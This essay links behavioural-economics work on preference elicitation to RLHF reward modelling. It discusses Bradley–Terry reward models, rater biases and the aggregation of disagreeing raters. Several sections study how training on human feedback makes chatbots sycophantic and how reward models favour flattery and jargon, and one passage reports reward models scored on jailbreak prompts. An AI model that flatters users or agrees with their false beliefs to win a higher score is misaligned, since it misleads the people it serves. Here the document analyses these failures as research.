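The statistician Leonard Savage described a subtler case from his own experience. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. Savage then pictured each option as a lottery with 100 tickets, and saw that in both pairs the two options paid the same amount on 89 tickets. On the other 11, both pairs offered the same choice, between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided to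 take the $500,000, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

Purification can also be done statistically. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions. They propose fitting a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give losses extra weight, then removing both distortions and choosing the treatment based on the preferences that remain. These preferences may differ from what the patient would really have chosen, since real choices may contain the same distortions.

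Purification would probably identify the apple as the office worker's true preference if the swap was a lapse of self-control. In that case, the model trained on four o'clock purchases would have moved her survey answer away from what she truly prefers.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form preferences. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine him with perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control, but the same feelings. He now knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not settle which is better overall, he makes no reasoning error by still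 choosing whichever is more prominent. Removing all of a person's errors may therefore still leave them without a single consistent preference.

They also question whether people who share Savage's first reaction have made an error. The correction used for the doctor's patient treats these people as if they had misjudged the probabilities, but the question states the probabilities. After reflection, Savage made his preferences consistent by changing one answer, but someone else could do so by changing the other.

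Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification does not need an inner agent. Beck bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. This answers the complaint about hidden psychology, but Savage cannot tell from consistency alone which of his two preferences to give up.

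The objection is strongest against the assumption that everyone has a consistent preference about everything. It is weak for the energy tariffs, where Infante and colleagues accept that calling the choices mistakes may be reasonable. They also accept corrections that make more modest claims. In what they call regularisation, the doctor could adjust the patient's answers to fit a consistent model because a decision has to be made, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They think there may be no fact about whether the office worker truly prefers the apple. They point to Sugden's proposal to value people's opportunities to choose instead of their supposed preferences.

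### Preferences formed by the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often do not have a preference until someone asks for it. They work one out on the spot, and the result depends on how the question is put. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

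- **The safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- **The long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and about half of the gamblers chose each one. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

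The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They offered stronger incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent and tested many other explanations, but the reversals remained. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced about 90% of the reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing, and 10% to circular preferences. The reversals occurred mainly because people priced the long shot too high relative to their choices. Slovic's explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the amount to win. When the prizes were things like dinners and cinema passes, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

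A similar reversal appeared in a question about road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

These results complicate the case for pairwise questions. Hey and colleagues found that choices between gambles were less noisy than prices, and used the choices as the standard for judging the other methods. But Slovic notes that calling a price too high does not show that the choice is the true preference. Two Bayesian questionnaires, one using choices and the other prices, could each reach a narrow posterior yet rank the same bets in opposite orders.

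Preferences may become more stable with experience. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A supporter of purification could say that the traders had discovered their real preferences, but Slovic could equally say that they had learned from the market to be consistent.

Slovic applies the theory mainly to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about careers, surgery or the environment. The office worker has eaten plenty of apples and chocolate bars, so she may well have had a preference before anyone asked. For less familiar choices, Slovic draws on a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic that survey designers should work as architects who help people build a view they can defend, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing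 one. A good survey would then lead people carefully through the relevant considerations, whether or not their answers matched later behaviour. Simon and colleagues (2008) describe related research in which people's preferences change as they make a decision.

### Telling errors from changing preferences

People also answer the same question differently at different times. When participants in the life-stories study saw a pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) suggest in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that some of the variation in people's ratings of AI responses may come from judgments that change from one occasion to the next.

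A single retest cannot show why people change their answers. If everyone had fixed preferences but chose the wrong option by mistake on 15% of questions, about a quarter of answers would change. About as many would change if people made no mistakes but half of their answers depended on a mood that was equally likely to favor either option. Averaging many answers would recover the preference in the first case, but in the second it would produce a compromise that the person might never hold.

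Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, shows when a researcher can tell these apart. In Liang's model, the context of each choice triggers one of several preferences. The person usually follows it but sometimes makes an error, and the researcher sees the choices but not the contexts. The method picks the number of preferences $k$ that minimises

$$k + \frac{\varepsilon_k}{\bar p\, n}$$

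where $n$ is the number of choices, $\varepsilon_k$ is the number that the best $k$ preferences leave unexplained, and $\bar p$ is a figure slightly above the error rate. An extra preference is worth adding only if it explains more than $\bar p\,n$ further choices.

Suppose the office worker chooses between an apple and a chocolate bar on 100 days, and $\bar p$ is 10%, so a second preference has to explain more than 10 of her choices. If she picks chocolate 6 times, the method treats those choices as errors. If she picks it 40 times, the method infers two preferences.

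This works because errors tend to be scattered, while a second preference repeatedly produces the same departures. Liang proves that, with enough data, the method almost certainly finds the right number of preferences if there are few of them, errors are rare, and the preferences lead to different choices often enough. These conditions are strict. If all the changed answers in the life-stories study were slips, the error rate would be about 15%, and I calculate from Liang's condition that the guarantee could cover at most three preferences.

 

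Liang applies the method to the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. The data include only one observation per household, so the different preferences here belong to different households.

| Preferences allowed | Households left unexplained | Households explained by the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

Five preferences explain every household, but the fifth accounts for only eight households. If $\bar p$ is 5%, each preference has to explain more than 25 households, and the method stops at three preferences. If $\bar p$ is 15%, it stops at two.

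Finding the number of preferences is easier than finding the preferences themselves. Liang proves that when there are three or more preferences, some other set of the same size or smaller always explains the choices equally well, even if people never make errors. Two preferences can be recovered only if the best option under each is the worst under the other. Much of this difficulty arises because researchers don't see the context of each choice, so those who expect preferences to shift should record details such as the time of day.

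The method also cannot distinguish a preference from a mistake someone makes regularly. If the office worker gives in to temptation every day at four, her choices form a consistent pattern. The method can then rule out a random slip, but it counts the pattern as a preference whether or not she was right to choose the chocolate bar.

### Happiness as another standard

Some economists judge choices by whether they make people happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested how closely people's choices match what they think would make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 but left time for only 6. Respondents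 said which job they would choose, which would give them a happier life, or both.

In 83% of cases on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The figure ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the scenario, the group and how the question was asked. Agreement was lowest in scenarios designed to resemble decisions students considered important in their own lives.

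Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey twice to check. The rest is systematic. When one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped explain people's choices.

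This may mean that people care about things other than their own happiness, in which case a measure of happiness leaves out part of what they want. Or they may give too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as salary, and choose badly by their own standards. We can't tell from the survey which reading is right. It also compares two kinds of stated answer, because nobody actually took either job. The same researchers later studied medical students' choices of hospital residency, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn't Everything* reports that people often knowingly give up the most pleasant option for other things they value.

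Happiness is not an obvious replacement for choice as a standard. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2009) argues that measuring well-being directly and looking for hidden goals behind inconsistent choices both raise serious conceptual difficulties. Infante and colleagues add that people's reports of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about, a weakness that choices share. Similar doubts are part of the argument that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all.

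Still, real choices are not always more trustworthy than survey answers. Benjamin and colleagues point out that what people say may be more informative about their preferences when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts what they do. If temptation explains why the office worker bought the chocolate bar at four, her answer after lunch was already right, and training a model on the purchase would introduce an error.

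## How AI training from human feedback uses the same model

A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback shows people two responses to the same request and asks which is better. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices, much as a market researcher would with choices between cameras. The researcher uses the result to predict what people will buy, but the company uses it to change what the chatbot writes, so the same errors do more harm.

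### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of responses. Each comparison consists of a request $x$, the response they preferred, $y^+$, and the one they rejected, $y^-$.
2. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to any response $y$ to a request $x$.
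3. They adjust the chatbot so that its responses receive higher scores.

The second step assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' picks most probable, which means minimizing this loss over all $n$ comparisons:

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1+e^{-(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-))}\Big)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the winner scored 2 points higher than the loser, 0.69 if they scored the same, and 2.13 if the loser scored 2 points higher. The network therefore learns to give higher scores to the kinds of response that raters pick.

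The score is a latent utility. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) describes the usual assumption that some utility function guides people's choices but they cannot state it, so the machine has to infer it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the score as an approximation of human preferences, "not the ground-truth reward, which is unobserved".

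As with the curries and cakes, comparisons also don't determine the zero point. Raters only compare responses to the same request, so if both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the comparison shows which one raters thought was better, but not that neither was worth giving.

For the third step, write $\pi$ for the chatbot's probabilities of giving each response and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for its probabilities before this training. The goal is

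$$\max_{\pi}\;\; E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour. Training with a larger $\beta$ penalises that movement less relative to the score, so it favours high scores more strongly.

### What carries over from surveys

AI training from human feedback treats noise in almost the same way. A rater who misreads a response, or who would judge a close pair differently on another day, adds random error that averages out over many comparisons.

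The noise model's weaknesses also carry over to AI training. De Peuter and colleagues give an example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. If a London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%. A Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this rise, because in that model a new option can only reduce the other options' shares. De Peuter and colleagues' own model, in which people judge utilities imprecisely and also compare options feature by feature, fit four sets of human choices about 1% to 6% better than Bradley–Terry did. This could matter for AI feedback when raters see several responses at once.

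Developers can also choose comparisons by information gain. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) place options on a map where each person has an ideal point, and assume that people are less accurate at judging options that are further from their ideal point. At one noise setting, a person picks the nearer option 95% of the time when the two are at distances 1 and 2, but 63% of the time when they are at distances 10 and 11. Under a common model with constant noise, the second choice would be more predictable than the first.

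Nadagouda and colleagues calculate what the best pair would look like instead of searching through every possible pair. The pair's midpoint lies at the current estimate of the person's ideal, and its two options differ by a moderate amount in the direction the model is least sure about. If no such pair exists, their method looks for the most informative substitute among the available pairs. They apply the method to simulated preferences, text summaries and the settings of a simulated robot.

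Developers usually lack the real choices or later outcomes that would let them correct a bias most raters share. The snack experiment had real purchases to compare with the survey answers. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be data on whether the advice worked, or whether the user still thought well of it a month later. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preference data in AI to the economic theory of revealed preference. But paid raters don't need the answer or live with its consequences, so their picks are closer to stated preferences. Without data on real choices or outcomes, choosing better comparisons would only produce the same biased score with fewer comparisons.

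In some cases, however, a unit test or a proof checker can establish whether a response is correct, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts these cases with learned scores. Developers could use them to train a correction by learning how raters' picks of computer code relate to whether the code works. The correction would apply to legal advice only if the same relation held there, and nobody has properly tested that kind of transfer even between snacks and other products.

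### What raters reward

In the notation used for surveys, a rater's pick depends on $u_A - u_B + b$. A bias that raises both responses equally cancels, as it did when shoppers compared two steaks, so the damaging biases are those that favour one response over the other.

Response length is a commonly suspected source of bias in human feedback. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that raters consistently but only modestly favour longer responses. It is hard to say how much of this is bias, since a longer response may contain more useful detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and score. Both also made the reward model less accurate overall, and failures more than doubled on requests where raters did favour the longer response. As with cheap talk, reducing a suspected bias does not necessarily make the estimate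 more accurate.

A reward model can also exaggerate small tendencies in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people picked the response formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when only one was, and the response containing jargon 54.4% of the time when only one did.

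The researchers then rewrote responses to add one of these features while keeping the other content similar. In these pairs, people mildly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. Retraining them on examples in which the response with the added feature loses reduced this to 32.5%.

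The cause may be a lack of overlap, as with the snack prices. In ordinary training data, technical terms may often appear alongside real expertise, so a model can learn to reward the terms themselves. The rewritten responses contain the terms without the expertise. These pairs were deliberately artificial, and the human benchmark was small, with three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The figures show that the models can go wrong in this way, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

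Agreement with the user has received the most attention. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. This suggests that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a more mixed picture in three datasets:

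- **HH-RLHF**, from Anthropic, in which paid workers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves.
- **Chatbot Arena**, in which visitors to a public website voted between responses.
- **Community Alignment**, in which people in five countries chose among four responses.

An AI grader rated how strongly each response agreed with the user. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

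| Claim made by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of this preference is reasonable, because a good response should agree with a user who is right. The 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena are worrying because voters there tended to favour agreement with moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are, what they see and what they are told to judge, so a correction estimated on one dataset could make another worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even justified agreement can cause trouble, because a reward model trained on data where users are mostly right may learn that agreeing is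 good in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that one reason for the differences may be that people who rate responses to their own requests favour a response because they share the misconception in the request. The researchers predict that feedback from raters who did not write the requests would produce less flattery. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

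Replacing people with AI judges does not clearly help. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges picked the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges to train a small model. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

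### Why optimizing a biased score is worse than predicting with it

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters pick agreement over correction 62% of the time, so the reward model scores agreement 0.5 points higher. That gap accurately predicts what raters will pick, and the prediction stays at 62% however often anyone uses it.

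Training changes the chatbot instead. The solution to the training goal is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

This multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$:

| Strength of training, $\beta$ | Share of responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

A mild tilt among raters has become near-certain agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When training is light, the rise in agreement is approximately

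$$\beta \times p(1-p) \times (\text{average score gap})$$

where $p$ is the original rate of agreement. In the example with $\beta=1$, this gives 10.5 points, close to the actual rise of 11. The formula also shows that a chatbot that almost never agrees with false beliefs is hard to corrupt by light training, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

The gap in average scores can be misleading when training is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5% score 5, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreeing responses then average only 0.25. Training with $\beta=0.1$ lowers agreement from 30% to about 29%, but training with $\beta=2$ raises it to 98%, because strong training heavily favors the few highest-scoring responses. A reward model could therefore pass a check on average scores and still produce a model that flatters users.

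Selecting for high scores can turn random errors into bias. If a developer generates 16 equally good responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the reward model probably overrated that response. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the winner's score is too high by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot generate several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on those questions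 and less common on the others, and both changes were in the direction their theory predicted. The 30–40% figure may be different for ordinary responses, because the model had been instructed to agree or to correct.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%. The penalty would not reduce the errors the chatbot was already making. Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, and the comparisons don't contain that information.

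### When raters want different things

So far the raters have shared a bias. Pooling their answers can also cause trouble when each of them reports their own preference correctly.

Suppose 60 people gain 1 unit of utility from response A compared with response B, and 40 people lose 5. On average, A is worse by 1.4 units per person. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it higher, because the data record which response each person preferred but not how strongly.

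Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

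The standard loss for training on human feedback provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that measures the average share of comparisons a response would win against the alternatives. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this rule favours broad acceptability over strong support.

The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose we add a response C, and the 60 people rank the responses A, B, C while the 40 rank them B, C, A. A now wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but B wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model scores B above A, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60 falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first again.

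Noise can help, as it did when people compared flats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who gain only 1 unit from A pick it 73% of the time, while those who lose 5 almost never do. In the first example, A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model would correctly favour B. But in a similar example with a 70–30 split, from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), A still wins 51% of noisy comparisons despite being worse on average. The paper shows that, in a simple version of the model, the standard method gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable, and these tend to be the people who care most.

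Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts that A beats B with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide range warns developers that people may disagree about the response, or may be judging it by different standards.

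They tested this with jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, using reward models trained on the HH-RLHF data. Some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model's data didn't include which was which. The failure rate is the share of jailbreaks for which the harmful response scored higher than a safe one. The cautious versions score each response at the first percentile of its range.

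| Reward model | Jailbreak failures | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a list of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse than the standard one without the caution, so the improvement comes from the caution. The test also scored existing responses rather than training a chatbot. The method was better at detecting hidden context. When the two kinds of rating were mixed, it correctly attributed more of the variation to missing information.

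Learning a range does not recover average utility. If 60% of people choose A, the result fits any two ranges whose means differ by about a quarter of their combined spread, whether the minority who prefer B would lose a little or a lot by getting A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick what they prefer, no method can reliably recover the average from comparisons alone.

Later methods add assumptions or require more data. Aouad and colleagues change the loss so that it counts only whether the model predicts the right winner. This recovers the average ranking if people differ symmetrically around the average. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulation did not assume symmetry. But it would not fix the 70–30 example, where the differences are lopsided and the majority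 still picks A.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's scores from a few of that person's comparisons. This avoids pooling people who disagree, but personalization can increase inappropriate agreement, which rose by 7 percentage points when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 chatbots a profile of the user just before a question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes other proposals, including a learning method that gives raters less reason to misreport their preferences. All of these approaches still require someone to decide how much each person's preference should count.

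### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that assist people with many kinds of task. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and may have no settled preference when those values conflict. Preferences also change as people learn or adapt to bad circumstances, and some are not acceptable to act on. A system that treats people's current preferences as the goal cannot tell whether a change in them comes from growth or manipulation, and changing what people want might be easier for it than providing it.

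Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually judge responses against a standard, such as helpfulness, rather than report what they want overall. The two can differ. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet some of them might think it wrong to build one. The researchers conclude that the target should be the standards appropriate to a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer.

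The argument is persuasive about the goal, but it changes the statistics less than it may seem to. If raters judge which response a good assistant would give, developers still have to infer a hidden quality from noisy comparisons, and raters may still mistake jargon for expertise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept comparisons as data about standards, and they accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually weigh cost against comfort. Their argument does change the ground truth, which would be people's considered agreement about the standard rather than their purchases or clicks.

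A defender of preferences could also say that AI should aim for what people would want if they were better informed. This handles users who hold false beliefs, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as only a partial answer, because someone who takes up a new way of life may come to value different things without being better informed. Their own proposal is also incomplete, because people disagree about what a good assistant should do, and if developers ask them, the answers are stated preferences that someone has to combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving a veto or extra weight to some people, such as those a harmful response would affect most, but people will disagree about that too.

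*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects preferences more completely. It opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences on the grounds that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a compromise by Kirk and colleagues, in which people can adjust a system to their liking within certain community rules.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which revises its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the update, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. Instructions have an advantage over ratings because the person who gives one usually has to live with the result. But instructions can conflict in the same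 way as other choices. The office worker might tell an assistant after lunch to order her an apple for four o'clock, then at four to order chocolate instead. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant still has to decide whether to remind her of the first.

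## Studies of what people tell AI systems and what they choose

People can instruct an AI assistant only if they can put what they want into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better by describing them or by making choices.

### Describing a preference or showing it

Ellis and Huang asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, while their earlier choices were still on the screen. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave the earlier choices to one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another, then checked how often each copy correctly predicted the new choices.

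The researchers randomly picked one set of 13 decisions, made either by the participant or by an agent acting for them, and paid out one of the chosen lotteries. Ellis and Huang call the instructions stated preferences, but unlike ordinary survey answers, the instructions could affect what participants earned. The experiment therefore tests how well people describe what they want and limits hypothetical bias.

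| What the agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent did fairly well without any information because some lotteries were clearly better than their alternatives. The instructions added 6 percentage points to this baseline, and the choices added 9.

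Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the harder questions. A Bayesian questionnaire would avoid the easy questions because their answers are predictable.

There may not be much room to improve on 74%. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75%. Chen and Liu note that people don't always repeat their choices between gambles.

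To find out why the participants' instructions did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each participant's 13 choices. An agent given only Claude's instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, significantly more than an agent given the participant's own instructions and about as many as one given the choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in these choices, though the participants' own conveyed less.

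Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty articulating their preferences. Low effort may explain part of this, since participants had to spend only a minute on the task. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Claude's instructions were also useful to a different model, GPT-5.4, which predicted 74% of choices after reading them. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions itself, it predicted only 71%, so an AI-written description is not always better than a person's.

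The more closely a participant's instructions resembled Claude's, the smaller the difference in accuracy between the two agents. Ellis and Huang's regression predicts a difference of 16 points when the texts are unrelated and about 8 points, or one question out of 13, when they have the same meaning. This evidence is therefore weaker than Ellis and Huang suggest when they say that the difference essentially disappears.

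### Who benefits, and who can tell

Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. These shares probably exaggerate how much people differ, because a single question changes a participant's score by almost 8 points.

The evidence that choices help is better for people whose preferences are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, as Savage's first reaction to the $500,000 gambles was. Ellis and Huang gave each participant four chances to show a reversal of this general kind. Among participants who showed none, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices.

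They suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences to describe, and may have to explain, for example, how they weigh probabilities as well as how much they value money. But the count also reflects carelessness, since someone who answered by flipping a coin would show two reversals on average. Carelessness would make a person harder to predict from any source, though it doesn't obviously explain why predictions based on the instructions worsened more.

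Before seeing the new lotteries, participants also chose which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most participants (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the agent with the instructions thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent with the choices correctly expected it to be more accurate but greatly overestimated its lead.

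This was hard to judge because participants had not seen either agent make a decision, and an average lead of 3 points is less than half a question out of 13, so which agent did better for a particular person was partly luck. With about 195 people in the comparison, the result is also compatible with a modest ability to pick the right agent, up to a success rate of about 63%.

Given a person's instructions and past choices, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the cases where the two conflicted, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference comes from how the companies train their models, but they did not test this.

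### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement

People usually express preferences about AI without money at stake. Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first said how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, including creativity, safety and factual content. They then had conversations with AI models, and up to four models answered the opening request in each conversation. The analysis covers 1,396 people who rated 29,347 of these responses, from 21 models, from 1 to 100.

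If people know what they value, those who say creativity matters should rate creative responses especially highly. Whether researchers find this depends on how they measure creativity.

One set of measures used features of the text: varied vocabulary for creativity, the frequency of numbers and capitalised words for factual content, and cautionary phrases for safety. On these measures, stated priorities had no detectable relation to ratings. A rise of one standard deviation in an attribute's stated importance increased how much that attribute raised ratings by only 0.08 points on average.

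The other measure was how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. Here the figure was 0.93 points, which is small but clearly above zero. The average relation disappeared when Chen and colleagues mismatched the attributes, for example by comparing the importance of one attribute with perceptions of another. People who valued an attribute thus gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found strong on it.

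Much of the apparent lack of self-knowledge may therefore come from poor text measures. Counts of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, were almost unrelated to how factual participants found a response. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the text measures, because perceptions averaged over many people contain less noise. Averaged perceptions also describe a model's general reputation, so they cannot show that someone recognised creativity in a particular response.

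Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature in the study, although the survey had not asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points. Some participants mentioned length in their written feedback, and those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. They estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give roughly no extra points for length. Participants' stated priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length.

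This suggests that people can describe what drives their ratings when the subject is concrete and they have seen examples. However, the automatic method for finding requests about length caught only about a fifth of them. Requests also had no detectable relation to the reward for length in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest match.

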